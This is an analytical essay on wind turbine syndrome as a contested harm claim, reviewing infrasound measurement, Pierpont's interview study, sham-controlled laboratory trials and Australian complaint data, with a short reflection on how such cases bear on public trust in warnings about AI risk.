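# Contested Harm Claims and Public Trust in Warnings about AI

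## Wind turbine syndrome and the question it raises about AI warnings

Wind turbine syndrome is a group of symptoms, including headache, nausea, dizziness and poor sleep, that some people living near wind turbines attribute to the machines. They most often blame infrasound, sound too low in pitch for people to hear at ordinary levels. The American paediatrician Nina Pierpont coined the term and argued for the condition in a self-published book, *Wind Turbine Syndrome* (2009). No health agency recognises it, as Chapman and Crichton point out in *The advent of noise and health complaints* (2017), and the International Classification of Diseases does not list it. The belief has persisted. In 2005 Pierpont's husband told a newspaper in upstate New York that heifers on a farm near turbines had monstrous heads and no eyes. In September 2026 the Euronews fact-check *Wind turbines cause animal malformations*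 (2026) examined a similar claim.

Wind turbine syndrome is a well-studied example of a contested harm claim, which is a disputed claim that something causes harm, based on weak or unsettled evidence. Such claims matter to people who warn about artificial intelligence because the public has heard many alarms before, some of them groundless, and can seldom check any of them for itself. How do contested harm claims spread? Do they make people less willing to believe better-supported warnings? And how can communicators keep trust in line with the evidence?

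Trust here means readiness to accept and act on what a source says without checking. Calibrated trust matches how often and how far the source is right, so more trust is not always better. A person might rely heavily on a health agency for measurements it makes every week and much less for a kind of forecast it has never made before. A false alarm is a warning after which the harm it named does not come. The warning may still have been reasonable. A town that evacuates before a hurricane acts sensibly even if the storm then turns out to sea. Wind turbine syndrome differs slightly because its proponents describe a harm already under way. Testing the cause might settle whether they are right, but waiting will not.

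### Infrasound and its measurement

Sound consists of fluctuations in pressure, and its frequency in hertz is the number of fluctuations per second. Most people hear between about 20 and 20,000 hertz. Infrasound lies below 20 hertz, but the boundary isn't sharp. Science Feedback's *No evidence to show that infrasound from wind turbines is harmful* explains that the deeper a sound is, the stronger it must be for the ear to detect it. According to an expert panel in Massachusetts, in its *Wind Turbine Health Impact Study* (2012), a sound below 20 hertz must exceed roughly 80 decebels to be heard, and a sound at 5 hertz must exceed 103.

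The decibel scale compares a sound's pressure, p, with a reference pressure, p₀, of 20 micropascals:

level in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(p / p₀)

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so small slips in the arithmetic become large errors. From 2005, Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources (BGR) put the infrasound from turbines at 100 decibels when the right figure was 64, according to the trade news service Windfair. Every 20 decibels multiply the pressure by ten, so the BGR overstated the pressure by a factor of about 63. The energy in a sound grows with the square of the pressure, so it overstated the energy by a factor of about 4,000, the figure given in *Faktencheck Infraschall* (2026), a fact sheet from the German wind industry association Bundesverband WindEnergie. Opponents of wind farms cited the agency's study for years. The BGR admitted the mistake in April 2021,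 and the minister responsible for the agency apologised.

Sound meters also apply filters, called weightings. The common one, A-weighting, follows the sensitivity of the ear, so it takes 50 decibels off a sound at 20 hertz and only 10 off a sound at 200 hertz. A-weighted readings, written dB(A), are therefore nearly useless for judging infrasound. Acousticians use G-weighting instead, which leaves a 10-hertz sound unchanged and sharply reduces sounds above 20 hertz. People start to hear infrasound at about 95 dB(G).

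Infrasound levels at homes near wind farms are generally well below that. *Health-Based Audible Noise Guidelines Account for Infrasound and Low-Frequency Noise* reports 58 to 60 dB(G) inside houses 450 to 900 metres from a turbine. It also cites earlier measurements at 1.5 kilometres, which were the same whether or not the turbines were running. A Polish study, *Response to Noise Emitted by Wind Farms*, found a wider range of 53 to 90 dB(G) at homes 204 to 1,726 metres away, with the infrasound still below the threshold of hearing. For comparison, *Wind Turbines and Human Health*, a review of about 60 papers by Knopper, Ollson and colleagues (2014), cites Australian readings of 72 dB(G) at 85 metres from a wind farm and 75 dB(G) at 25 metres from ocean waves. According to the environment ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia (Umweltministerium NRW), the wind itself produces most of the infrasound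 beyond about 300 metres.

The worry about infrasound has some basis, though. Infrasound can fade more slowly with distance than ordinary sound, losing about 3 decibels each time the distance doubles instead of 6. Close to a turbine, it can also come near the threshold. The Massachusetts panel listed an unfiltered reading of 95 decibels at 5 hertz, 100 metres from a two-megawatt turbine, which is only 8 decibels below the threshold, but cautioned that it could not vouch for the infrasound data it had collected.

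Infrasound may have effects even when it is inaudible. Salt and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Review of Audiovestibular Symptoms Following Exposure to Acoustic and Electromagnetic Energy*, note that it can stimulate the outer hair cells of the inner ear without exciting the inner hair cells, which are responsible for hearing. They are right that A-weighted measurements would miss this, but this does not establish that such stimulation makes anyone ill. The 2025 review *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* finds that most studies show no adverse effect at levels well below the hearing threshold. It also cites limited evidence of annoyance and disturbed sleep, and on that basis proposes outdoor limits, including a daytime limit of 90 decibels on the G-weighted scale.

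Much of what neighbours complain about is ordinary audible noise rather than infrasound. A turbine's familiar whoosh swells and fades about once a second as the blades turn. Although one beat per second sounds like a very low frequency, the noise itself is mostly much higher in pitch.

### What Pierpont did

Grist (2009) reported that Pierpont, who practised in Malone, a small town in northern New York, took up the subject after hearing of a proposed wind farm nearby. Chapman and Crichton write that she recruited through websites opposed to wind farms, with a notice asking for people who attributed health problems to turbines. One aim of the study stated in the notice was "to influence public policy, around the world". She picked, in her own words, "the most severely affected and most articulate subjects I could find" from those who came forward. Her sample was 38 people from ten families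 in five countries, ranging from a baby to a 75-year-old, all of whom had lived near turbines built since 2004.

Nina Pierpont interviewed 23 members of ten families by telephone, and they answered for the other members. She did not examine anyone. She asked about the periods before the turbines started, while the family lived beside them, and after it had moved or spent time away. The families described sleep disturbance, headache, ringing in the ears, vertigo, nausea, a racing heart, poor concentration, and panic attacks with a sensation of quivering inside the body. They said these symptoms eased when they left. Nine of the ten families eventually moved out.

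Pierpont proposed that wind turbines cause symptoms by disturbing the sense of balance. In a 2008 summary of her findings, reposted on a Wisconsin website in Better Plan's *What Does A Pediatric Physician Say About Living Too Close To Industrial* (2008), she suggested that turbines make the organs of the chest vibrate, which disturbs the internal sensors that detect which way is down. In her account, the confused signal reaches brain regions that link balance with fear, which would explain panic in people with no history of anxiety. The book's summary more broadly describes noise or vibration, especially at low frequencies, disturbing balance and position sense. As evidence, she reported that people prone to motion sickness or migraine, or with damaged inner ears, suffered more, and that the pattern was statistically significant. She recommended keeping turbines at least two kilometres from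 homes.

According to Grist, the British acoustician Geoff Leventhall objected that the beating heart and moving ribcage already generate infrasound that would drown out any from a turbine.

Pierpont's account of how firmly she had proved her case varies. In the book's summary she writes that "Wind turbines cause wind turbine syndrome", and a page later that further research must establish the physical causes. *Hot air of hysteria* (McCredie, 2012) quotes her website, where she explained that she had never set out to prove the link because "This was already obvious" from what her subjects had told her.

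Pierpont published the study as a book through a small press she ran with her husband, not in a scientific journal. Her husband edited the book and campaigned against wind power. She described it as peer-reviewed, but she had chosen the reviewers herself and printed their praise. The findings could still be true, but nobody independent could make her correct the study before it reached the public.

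### Why the interviews cannot show a cause

The decisive flaw is how Pierpont chose participants. To learn whether turbines make people ill, a researcher has to compare how common the symptoms are in people who live near turbines and in similar people who do not. Pierpont included a family only if it lived near a turbine and at least one member had severe symptoms. The Massachusetts panel pointed out that choosing people for both their symptoms and their closeness to a turbine guarantees a link between turbines and illness in the data, whether or not there is a real one.

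The complaints Pierpont recorded are also common everywhere. Science Feedback reports that estimates of sleep disorders among adults range from 23 to 56 per cent, depending on the country. Even if turbines were harmless, one would expect several hundred of every thousand adults living beside them to sleep badly, and ten troubled families would be easy to find. She also left out households that might have complicated her findings, including some in which one spouse was, in her words, "clearly committed to staying in the house" and played down the other's account.

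Pierpont's defenders have a better reply than her critics usually allow. In an expert opinion for Wisconsin's utility regulator, the consultant Carl Phillips (2010) argued that the evidence fits a case-crossover design, a respected method in which each person serves as his or her own comparison. If symptoms start near the turbines, stop elsewhere and return when the person goes home, a separate control group matters less. Phillips added that people do not abandon their houses lightly. The Acoustic Ecology Institute, which thought activists were relying far too heavily on preliminary work, also held that complaints about the small sample and missing controls misread what Pierpont was doing. In *Wind power is safe, unlike this flawed medical research*, McCaffery, on behalf of the wind industry, quotes the view of Britain's National Health Service website that the study was small and weakly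 designed, with no comparison group. The defenders' argument is a fair answer to that criticism.

Comparing the families' health near the turbines with their health away from them does not show that the sound made them ill. The families knew when they were near the turbines, so any effects of their expectations would have come and gone with the sound. Moving house also changes many other things. Pierpont's subjects were recalling their earlier health after they had made up their minds about the cause. Swedish reviewers, whose findings Canary Media reports, noted that nobody had measured the sound in these homes and that surveys covering more than 1,600 people contradicted her results. The abandoned houses are good evidence that the distress was severe, which few people doubted, but not of what caused it.

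The Massachusetts panel called the reports of recovery suggestive and worth following up. That seems about right for 38 histories taken by telephone, which are enough to justify a proper test.

### Suffering, cause and source

People arguing about wind farms tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the neighbours suffer, whether infrasound is the reason, and whether the person saying so is credible.

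Nothing in the criticism of Pierpont's methods suggests that the families made their symptoms up. McCredie scorns the syndrome but thinks doctors should take such patients seriously, without treating their self-diagnosis as established fact. There is also decent evidence that turbines bother people in ordinary ways. Knopper and colleagues found that audible noise annoys some neighbours, especially above 40 dB(A), and that this annoyance may go along with poor sleep.

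Infrasound is a much weaker explanation. Knopper and colleagues judged it unlikely to affect health at all. Other possible explanations include the audible noise, the sight of the turbines and the nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms because they expect harm. Laboratory experiments with infrasound suggest that this can happen. Annoyance also depends a good deal on people's circumstances. In a Dutch survey that the Massachusetts panel reviewed, only 3 per cent of the people who earned money from the turbines found them annoying, although they noticed the noise as much as their neighbours did. Some of them may have been able to switch the turbines off, so their attitude may not fully explain the low figure.

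A source's methods, record and incentives help readers decide whether to believe it, but they don't settle whether a particular claim is true. Pierpont was unreliable about the cause of her subjects' illness but may have accurately reported how ill they felt. The German geoscience agency looked like a far better source, yet its figure was wrong by 36 decibels for more than a decade. The wind industry was right about that mistake, although it has a strong incentive to play down complaints. Readers who judge by reputation alone will get some of these cases wrong, as will those who conclude from one bad study that people near wind farms have nothing to complain about.

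### Where the comparison with AI stops

Infrasound is unusually easy to test because people cannot hear it, so experimenters can switch it on and off without anyone in the room knowing. Researchers in Finland and Australia have done this and have not found that infrasound makes people ill. Sham exposures, in which participants believe the sound is on when it is off, separate the effect of the sound from that of the belief.

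Many warnings about AI cannot be tested in a sham-controlled experiment, because they concern systems that nobody has built or events that have not happened. The difficulty is greatest for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If such a catastrophe happened, it would be too late to learn from it. If it did not, people could still disagree for years about whether the warning had been mistaken, had come early, or had prevented the catastrophe because somebody heeded it.

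Some claims about AI can be tested, such as claims about how an existing system behaves. In 2026 a claim spread that infrasound from data centres makes people living nearby ill, and researchers can test it with the same kind of blind trials as the claim about turbines.

The weakness of the case for wind turbine syndrome is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Audiences may, however, behave similarly in how they pick up a warning they cannot check, pass it on, and revise their opinion of whoever gave it. The comparison is limited because a person living beside a wind farm has a visible machine and a real headache to connect, while most people who hear that AI might end in catastrophe have neither. Forecasts cannot reasonably be held to the standard of a blind trial, but forecasters should still give their listeners something to examine, such as the steps of the argument, the behaviour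 of present systems that the argument relies on, and how their earlier predictions turned out.

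## Laboratory experiments on infrasound and expectation

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of infrasound from the effects of believing it harmful, which Pierpont's interviews could not do. They give fairly strong evidence that infrasound at the levels turbines produce does not cause the symptoms, at least for exposures of up to three days. They also show that alarming information leads people to report more symptoms. It is much less certain how much of the illness near wind farms this effect explains.

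### How a sham-controlled experiment works

The researchers first ask participants about their symptoms, because healthy people have plenty of them on an ordinary day. They then randomly assign each participant to watch either a video suggesting that infrasound makes people ill or a reassuring one. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in other respects.

Every participant then sits through two sessions, one with infrasound and one with a sham exposure. The researchers vary the order so that boredom or tiredness does not always affect the same condition, and they tell participants that infrasound is present both times. The experiment is double-blind, so the person running the session does not know which exposure is real either and cannot give it away.

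The two videos and two exposures give four combinations. If infrasound causes symptoms, people should feel worse in the real session than in the sham one, whichever video they saw. If expectation causes them, the alarmed group should feel worse in both sessions. If infrasound harms only people who are afraid of it, the alarmed group should feel worse mainly in the real session.

The blinding covers only the sound. Participants know which video they watched, and some will guess what the researchers expect to find.

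### The Auckland experiments

*Can Expectations Produce Symptoms From Infrasound Associated With Wind Turbines?* (Crichton, Dodd and colleagues, 2013) used this design with 54 students at the University of Auckland, 27 in each group. Both videos lasted just under six minutes. The alarming one showed television footage, available on the internet, of people describing symptoms they blamed on local wind farms. In the other, experts explained that turbine infrasound would not cause symptoms. Each student was then exposed to ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of the sham, and rated 24 symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extreme).

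Among people who watched the alarming video, average concern about the health effects of turbine sound rose from 44 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 37 to 38 in the reassured group. The average number of symptoms changed as follows.

| | Before and during real infrasound | Before and during sham |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming video | 6.6 → 8.9 | 6.4 → 8.2 |
| Reassuring video | 6.2 → 5.9 | 6.6 → 6.3 |

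The size of each effect follows from the changes in these averages:

effect of expectation = (2.3 + 1.8)/2 − (−0.3 − 0.3)/2 = 2.35 symptoms

effect of infrasound = (2.3 − 0.3)/2 − (1.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.25 symptoms

Only expectation had a statistically significant effect. Crichton and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37, so the choice of video accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in how much people's symptom counts changed. They found no sign that infrasound and fear had to act together.

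The Auckland experiment is much better evidence about expectation than about turbines, because its infrasound was extremely weak. The 5-hertz tone was played at 40 decibels, about 63 decibels below the hearing threshold the Massachusetts panel gives for that frequency. A later Australian trial used about 90 decibels, a pressure a few hundred times as great. Someone who believes turbine infrasound is harmful could therefore accept the Auckland result without changing their mind.

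A secondary claim, that the video influenced which symptoms the alarmed students felt, is also weaker than it looks. The study presented half of the 24 symptoms as typical of infrasound, such as headache and ear pressure, and half as less typical, such as a sore jaw. The researchers based the claim on the alarmed students reporting more of the typical kind during both sessions. But during real infrasound the average count rose by about 1.2 for both kinds, and typical symptoms rose clearly faster only in the sham session. A general increase in complaints would explain most of this pattern.

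Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the alarmed students felt worse or were just more likely to report what they felt. They found no effect of infrasound on heart rate or blood pressure in either group.

Crichton, Dodd and colleagues ran a second experiment, reported in *The Power of Positive and Negative Expectations to Influence Reported Symptoms*, to test whether good expectations could do the opposite. They recruited 60 undergraduates and showed half a film about the supposed dangers of turbine infrasound. The other half learned that infrasound also comes from wind and ocean waves, and that people had reported it to be good for their health. (Some alternative practitioners sell infrasound devices as therapy for much the same complaints that opponents of wind farms attribute to turbines.) In two seven-minute sessions, both groups then listened to the same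 audible wind farm sound, recorded a kilometre away, with weak infrasound added.

In the group that saw the negative film, the average number of symptoms rose from 5.2 to 7.2 in the first session and 8.2 in the second. In the positive group it fell from 6.7 to 5.2 and then 4.2. Mood followed the same pattern. Afterwards, 77 per cent of the negative group said their symptoms had got worse during the sessions, compared with 10 per cent of the positive group.

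This experiment had no sham session, so it cannot show what the infrasound itself did. It can show the effect of the films, since both groups heard identical sound, but no group watched anything neutral. Crichton and colleagues conclude that neutral or benign information would probably cancel out the reports of symptoms, but they tested only a film that promised benefits. They also didn't show the positive film to people who were already worried, as a health agency would usually have to do.

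### How expecting symptoms might produce them

*The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* (Crichton, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes several ordinary processes that can combine to produce the nocebo effect. A person who expects symptoms pays closer attention to their body and notices sensations they would otherwise have missed. Worry also causes physical symptoms, including a dry mouth and a rapid heartbeat, and disturbs sleep. The person then attributes all of this to the turbine. After that, seeing or hearing the turbine can be enough to trigger anxiety, and the resulting symptoms seem to confirm the original fear.

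A named syndrome with a published list of symptoms makes this easier, because people then know what to look for. Medical students are known for thinking they have the diseases they are studying.

Expectation may create a symptom, as when anxiety makes the heart race, or it may only lead people to blame an existing symptom on a new cause. The Auckland students reported six or seven symptoms on average before any sound played, so they already had many symptoms they could have blamed on the sound. Someone who has always slept badly and now blames a wind turbine is not more ill than before, though they may be more distressed.

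Research on other technologies suggests that worry may go with real bodily changes as well as extra complaints. Crichton and colleagues cite a study of sleep in ten German villages. Researchers monitored people for 12 nights while an experimental mobile phone mast sent out either real or sham signals. People slept no differently under the real signals than under the sham ones. But those who worried about masts slept worse, both by objective measures and by their own account. This evidence is weaker than the Auckland experiments in one respect, because the researchers did not assign worry at random, and anxious people may sleep badly wherever they live.

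### The Woolcock trial

According to the review *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound*, infrasound has caused nausea, dizziness and vibration of the body in laboratory experiments, but only at levels higher than those from turbines. The Auckland experiments used levels far lower than turbines can produce. The Woolcock Institute of Medical Research in Sydney ran the most thorough test at a realistic level and described its results in *Wind farm 'noise' not harmful*.

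The Woolcock researchers recruited 37 healthy adults aged 18 to 72 who were unusually sensitive to noise. Each was to spend three 72-hour stays in a sleep laboratory fitted out like a studio flat, with at least ten days at home between stays. During one stay, loudspeakers produced infrasound modelled on recordings from wind turbines, at a peak level of about 90 decibels, which the Woolcock Institute equates with living 390 metres from a turbine. During another, the sham, the same loudspeakers ran, but engineers had wired them so that the cones' movements cancelled out and produced no infrasound. During the remaining stay, participants heard recorded road and aircraft noise.

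The engineers controlled the sound from a locked box and never met the participants. When the researchers asked afterwards, no participant or staff member could tell the infrasound from the sham.

The main measure was how many minutes people spent awake after first falling asleep. With infrasound they were awake for 1.4 minutes less than with the sham, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.6 minutes less to 3.9 minutes more. The trial therefore cannot rule out a very slight disturbance, but it makes one of more than about four minutes a night unlikely. Traffic noise kept people awake for an extra 6.1 minutes. This shows that the trial could detect a fairly small effect, which answers the objection that the equipment or the participants were too insensitive to show one.

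The researchers also measured brain activity, blood pressure, hormones, reaction time, mood and a list of symptoms associated with wind turbine syndrome, which participants rated 12 times per stay. Nobody developed anything resembling the syndrome. Five of the 62 outcomes differed significantly between infrasound and sham, and chance alone would produce about three. None of the five clearly pointed to harm, and three, including blood pressure, suggested slightly better health during infrasound.

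In the Woolcock Institute's statement, lead investigator Nathaniel Marshall says the team has shown "conclusively" that turbine infrasound does not cause these problems. He also says it is "really improbable" that infrasound causes ill health or disturbs sleep, which better describes what a trial of 37 people can establish. The institute adds that the results are consistent with the nocebo effect. That is true, but the researchers didn't vary what participants expected. The trial is evidence against infrasound as a cause, but it doesn't establish which of the other explanations is right.

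The study also had some technical limits. The air conditioning produced about 39 decibels of background noise, which may have disturbed sleep a little in every condition and so hidden a small difference between them. The loudspeakers could not reproduce the lowest component of the turbine signal, at 0.8 hertz, and started at 1.6 hertz, although the dominant infrasound from large turbines is at around 1 hertz.

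### The Finnish tests of people with symptoms

Experiments on healthy volunteers, such as students, could miss a small minority who are unusually sensitive to infrasound, if such a minority exists. Even the noise-sensitive adults in Sydney were not chosen for having symptoms they blamed on turbines. A Finnish project, commissioned by the government, looked for people who reported such symptoms.

Maijala, Turunen and colleagues (2020), in *Infrasound Does Not Explain Symptoms Related to Wind Turbines*, first sent questionnaires to residents within 20 kilometres of four wind power areas. Of the 1,351 who replied, 70 (5 per cent) reported symptoms they linked to turbine infrasound, most commonly ear complaints and poor sleep. Among respondents living within 2.5 kilometres of a turbine, 15 per cent reported such symptoms. Only 28 per cent of those contacted had replied, which might have inflated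 the figures if people with complaints were more likely to reply. The researchers so telephoned 318 people who had not replied, and found symptoms in 5 per cent of them as well.

Three-quarters of respondents with symptoms saw infrasound as a high or extreme risk to their own health, compared with a tenth of all respondents. Nearly half of those with symptoms also blamed vibration or electromagnetic fields from the turbines. This fits the nocebo account, but falling ill near a turbine would also give a person reason to think turbines dangerous, and a single survey cannot show which came first. Living within 2.5 kilometres of the turbines was still associated with more symptoms after the researchers adjusted for people's opinions. Something about living close seems to matter, perhaps audible noise, the view, or anxiety that the opinion questions did not capture.

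The laboratory part involved 26 people, 11 of whom said that turbines made them ill. The researchers had advertised for participants through the survey and local media, and had approached groups campaigning against wind power. They used the recordings with the most infrasound from areas where residents had complained. The participants sat in a small sealed room, which let the equipment reproduce frequencies well below 1 hertz, so the Finnish tests covered the part of the signal that the Sydney loudspeakers did not reproduce.

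In the first test, participants heard two short samples of turbine sound and said whether they were the same. In half of the pairs the samples were identical. In the others, the researchers had filtered one of them, in some cases removing only the infrasound. They scored performance with a standard measure of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the share of different pairs that a person correctly calls different, F is the share of identical pairs the person wrongly calls different, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Subtracting Z(F) corrects for people who say "different" too readily. Someone who only guesses scores about 0, while someone who says "different" for 69 per cent of the different pairs and 31 per cent of the identical ones scores about 1.

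When the researchers removed only the infrasound, the average score was 0.21 for recordings made at the wind farm, 0.21 for those from residents' yards and −0.17 for those from inside houses. None of these scores differed reliably from guessing. When they removed everything below 100 hertz, including low sounds that people can hear, the score for the wind farm recordings rose to 0.92, so participants could do the task when the difference was audible. Those who reported symptoms were no better than the rest at detecting infrasound, and on average did slightly worse.

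In the second test, participants rated how annoying they found ten-second sounds. Removing the infrasound made no consistent difference to their ratings, and Maijala and colleagues report that participants with symptoms did not find the samples with infrasound more annoying than participants without symptoms did. The project's journal article, *Annoyance, perception, and physiological effects of wind turbine infrasound* (2021), also reports that infrasound did not affect the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating.

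The group had only eleven people, and its average could hide one person with a genuine sensitivity. But the participants had said that turbines made them ill, and they listened to some of the strongest infrasound the researchers had recorded. If infrasound quickly caused their symptoms, one would expect the results to show at least some effect.

### The Polish experiments

One experiment did find more complaints among people exposed to turbine infrasound. In *Does Stochastic and Modulated Wind Turbine Infrasound Affect Human Mental Performance*, Małecki, Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues (2023) tested 129 acoustics students during classes lasting 70 to 80 minutes. Concert loudspeakers played filtered turbine infrasound to 64 of them and a steady low-frequency signal to 22, while the other 43 had only the background noise. At the end, the students took a three-minute attention test and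 filled in a questionnaire.

The test scores did not differ. But 30 per cent of the students exposed to turbine infrasound reported pressure changes in the head, compared with 9 per cent of those exposed only to background noise, and 34 per cent reported physical or mental discomfort, compared with 14 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that the students could tell something was going on. The loudspeakers performed poorly below 10 hertz and produced more sound than intended near 20 hertz, at the edge of normal hearing. Almost half of the students in the infrasound group said they noticed a change in the conditions, twice the share among those with background noise alone. Małecki and colleagues also suspect unintended perception, along with uncontrolled background infrasound and tiredness before the class. In addition, whole classes of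 8 to 12 students received the same condition, so there were only 15 independent units, and a stuffy room or a dull lesson could have affected everyone in a class at once. I would not dismiss the result altogether, but it is weak evidence compared with a trial in which nobody could detect the infrasound.

A later Polish experiment tested audible turbine noise. RenewEconomy's *No more stressful than road traffic noise* reports that a team at Adam Mickiewicz University played turbine recordings to 45 volunteers without telling them what they were hearing. The volunteers' performance on reasoning and attention tasks did not suffer, and they rated the noise as no more stressful than road traffic. About 93 per cent did not find it intrusive. The team attributes the low stress to the volunteers not knowing the source, since other studies have found more stress when people knew they were hearing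 turbines. That is plausible, but a direct test would need a second group who heard the same recordings and knew what they were.

### Are the effects of expectation too small?

Soon after the first Auckland experiment appeared, the Acoustic Ecology Institute objected that its results were too modest to explain what some neighbours of wind farms describe. In *Do negative expectations cause wind turbine health effects?*, the institute calculated that symptoms during exposure averaged 1.67 out of 6 in the reassured group and between 1.94 and 2.13 in the alarmed group, a difference too small to make people leave their homes. It accepted that expectation probably contributed to the symptoms but objected to treating it as the only cause.

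The arithmetic is right, and it is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks the experiment explained wind turbine syndrome, but it does not show that expectation has only small effects outside the laboratory. The students watched one short video about a machine they did not live beside, whereas a resident may hear warnings for years, from people they trust, about turbines they can see from home. In the second Auckland experiment, the negative group's total symptom score rose by 3.6 points in the first session and by 7.2 in the second. This suggests that fear and symptoms can reinforce each other, but 14 minutes is far too short to show how far this would go, and people might equally get used to the turbines.

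Averages can also hide a few strong reactions, as AEI itself pointed out. The first experiment offers some support for this. During real infrasound, changes in the total severity of symptoms varied much more among the alarmed students than among the reassured ones, with standard deviations of 11.7 and 6.8 points. Only a minority of neighbours report symptoms near wind farms, so an effect that is small on average but large in a few people would fit that pattern, though it would not prove that expectation is the cause.

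Research on ultrasound, which is too high-pitched to hear, ran into the same difficulty. The double-blind experiment in *Effects of very high-frequency sound and ultrasound on humans part II* (2018) found no symptoms from the sound and only small nocebo effects. It did not reproduce the severe symptoms some members of the public had reported. The researchers suggested that the sound might have been too weak or too brief, or that they had not created a strong enough expectation. The last explanation would be hard to test ethically, because researchers cannot frighten people for months to measure the effect on their health.

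### Longer exposures and sensitive people

Experiments that expose people to infrasound for ten minutes, or even an hour, provide little evidence about living beside a turbine. The Woolcock trial largely overcomes this limitation for effects that appear within three days, but not for effects that take months or years. It is still a fair test of the syndrome as many sufferers describe it, since they say that symptoms come on soon after exposure begins.

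In a longer study described by Science Feedback, participants kept a loudspeaker in their bedrooms for 28 nights, and half of them received infrasound. Their health, sleep and mental abilities did not change. According to Małecki and colleagues, the infrasound was at 6 hertz and stronger than the levels observed at wind farms. The trial's researchers did find a reduction in grey matter in parts of the brain involved in movement, hearing and language. This is hard to interpret because there was no accompanying change in behaviour or symptoms, and it comes from a single pilot study. The trial is worth repeating at levels that turbines produce.

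Salt and colleagues' suggestion that the body may register inaudible infrasound also remains open. *A Review of the Possible Perceptual and Physiological Effects of Wind Turbine Noise*, by Carlile, Davy and colleagues, finds the evidence for such effects inconclusive but strong enough to take seriously. People's hearing thresholds can differ by 20 decibels, according to *Analysis of Noise Generated by Wind Turbines*, so a few may hear infrasound that their neighbours cannot. Inaudible infrasound may also alter how people hear other noise. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* cites an experiment in which participants, some of whom said turbine noise disturbed their sleep, could not detect infrasound at typical levels, but it interfered with their perception of higher-pitched sound. The Woolcock trial could not have detected this effect because it played infrasound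 without the audible noise of a turbine.

These are reasons for further research rather than evidence that infrasound makes people ill. The Finnish participants had symptoms but heard only short samples, while the Australian participants stayed for days but were healthy. Both projects could therefore have missed a rare sensitivity that takes days to appear, though neither found any sign of one. The most useful next experiment would combine the two approaches by exposing people who say that turbines make them ill to real and sham infrasound over several days, with audible turbine noise playing throughout.

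## Field studies of where complaints about wind farms arose

The laboratory trials lasted days or weeks, but people live beside wind farms for years, so researchers have also studied where and when neighbours complained and whether their health changed after turbines arrived. Nobody assigned the turbines or the campaigns against them at random, so most of the patterns have more than one possible explanation.

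### Complaints at 51 Australian wind farms

In *The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms*, Chapman, St. George and colleagues (2013) tried to count everyone who had complained about noise or health at any Australian wind farm operating between 1993 and 2012. In September 2012 they asked the owners of all 51 farms how many people lived within five kilometres, how many had complained, when the first complaint came, and whether opponents had campaigned locally. They checked the answers against submissions to three government inquiries and against press and broadcast reports from August 2011 to January 2013. Where the numbers differed, they used the higher figure. They counted anyone who said an operating wind farm affected them personally, even if the person had only told a newspaper.

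If turbines make people ill directly, complaints should appear around all wind farms of similar size, soon after the blades start turning. If the illness spreads through alarming information, complaints should appear where and when campaigners are active.

Thirty-three farms (65 per cent) had never had a complaint, including 18 of the 34 larger ones. Western Australia's 13 farms and Tasmania's three had none. Nationwide, 129 people had complained, about 1 in 254 of those living within five kilometres of a wind farm, and 94 of them lived near just six farms. All but 13 of the 129 first complained in or after March 2009, around the time opponents began to emphasise health.

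The farm-by-farm data show how closely complaints matched campaigning:

| | Farms with complaints | Farms without complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents campaigned locally | 15 | 1 |
| No local campaign recorded | 3 | 32 |

Only four of the 129 complainants lived near a farm with no recorded campaign.

Chapman and colleagues also point to long delays before anyone complained. Campaigners say that turbines can cause symptoms within twenty minutes, yet the first complaint came more than 13 years after the turbines started at Crookwell, in New South Wales, and seven years after they started at Lake Bonney, in South Australia. At five other farms, people complained about expected health problems before the turbines were running.

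### What the pattern can prove

The Australian record is hard to reconcile with the idea that large turbines quickly make some fixed share of their neighbours ill. At Wattle Point, in South Australia, 560 people lived within five kilometres of 55 turbines for seven years without a complaint. Opponents of wind farms reply that only susceptible people suffer, as with motion sickness, but most farms of that size should have a few susceptible people living nearby.

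The timing of the complaints is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 116 people who first complained in or after March 2009, 104 lived near farms that had only opened since then, so they had no working turbines to complain about earlier. Comparing old farms with new ones is more informative. By the end of 2012, 6 of the 35 farms that opened before 2009 had drawn complaints, compared with 12 of the 16 newer ones, which had been open for much less time. Campaigning is a plausible explanation for this difference, but the newer farms may also have differed in size or distance from houses.

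The figure of 1 in 254 also makes complaints look rarer than they were around the larger farms. More than a quarter of the residents counted live three or four kilometres from a single small turbine in Newcastle, New South Wales. Around the larger farms the rate was about 1 in 100, and around one South Australian farm, Hallett 2, it was 13 out of 120. The population estimates are also rough. At Macarthur, in Victoria, the study lists 21 complainants but only 15 residents within five kilometres. Cathedral Rocks, one of the farms without complaints, had no residents within that distance.

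Complaints are also a poor measure of how many people suffer, because many people who sleep badly never write to a company or a newspaper. In the Finnish survey, the share of close neighbours who blamed symptoms on infrasound was far higher than the share of Australians who complained. Opponents add that confidentiality clauses silence some neighbours. Chapman and colleagues answer that such clauses usually cover the sum paid, and that one landowner who had hosted turbines at Lake Bonney complained publicly without legal trouble.

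Wind farm owners had a reason to report few complaints, and the press check covered only the last year and a half. The count could therefore have missed early complaints more easily than recent ones. Chapman and colleagues reply that campaigners would have publicised any early cases they knew of. That argument is persuasive for dramatic illnesses, but less so for complaints like that of someone who rang the company about the noise in 2004 and then gave up.

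Complaints could also have led to campaigns. Angry residents form opposition groups, and outside campaigners go where people will listen to them. The study records whether a campaign took place at each farm but not when it began, so it cannot show which came first. Sarah Laurie of the Waubra Foundation, the best-known Australian group warning of illness from wind farms, argued that residents of Toora, Waubra and Cape Bridgewater had reported symptoms before the foundation existed. Chapman and colleagues respond that other groups were already spreading health claims, and cite a newspaper advertisement from November 2009. But the first complaint at Waubra came in March 2009, as the turbines started up. I think influence probably ran both ways, with campaigners finding existing discontent and describing it in medical terms.

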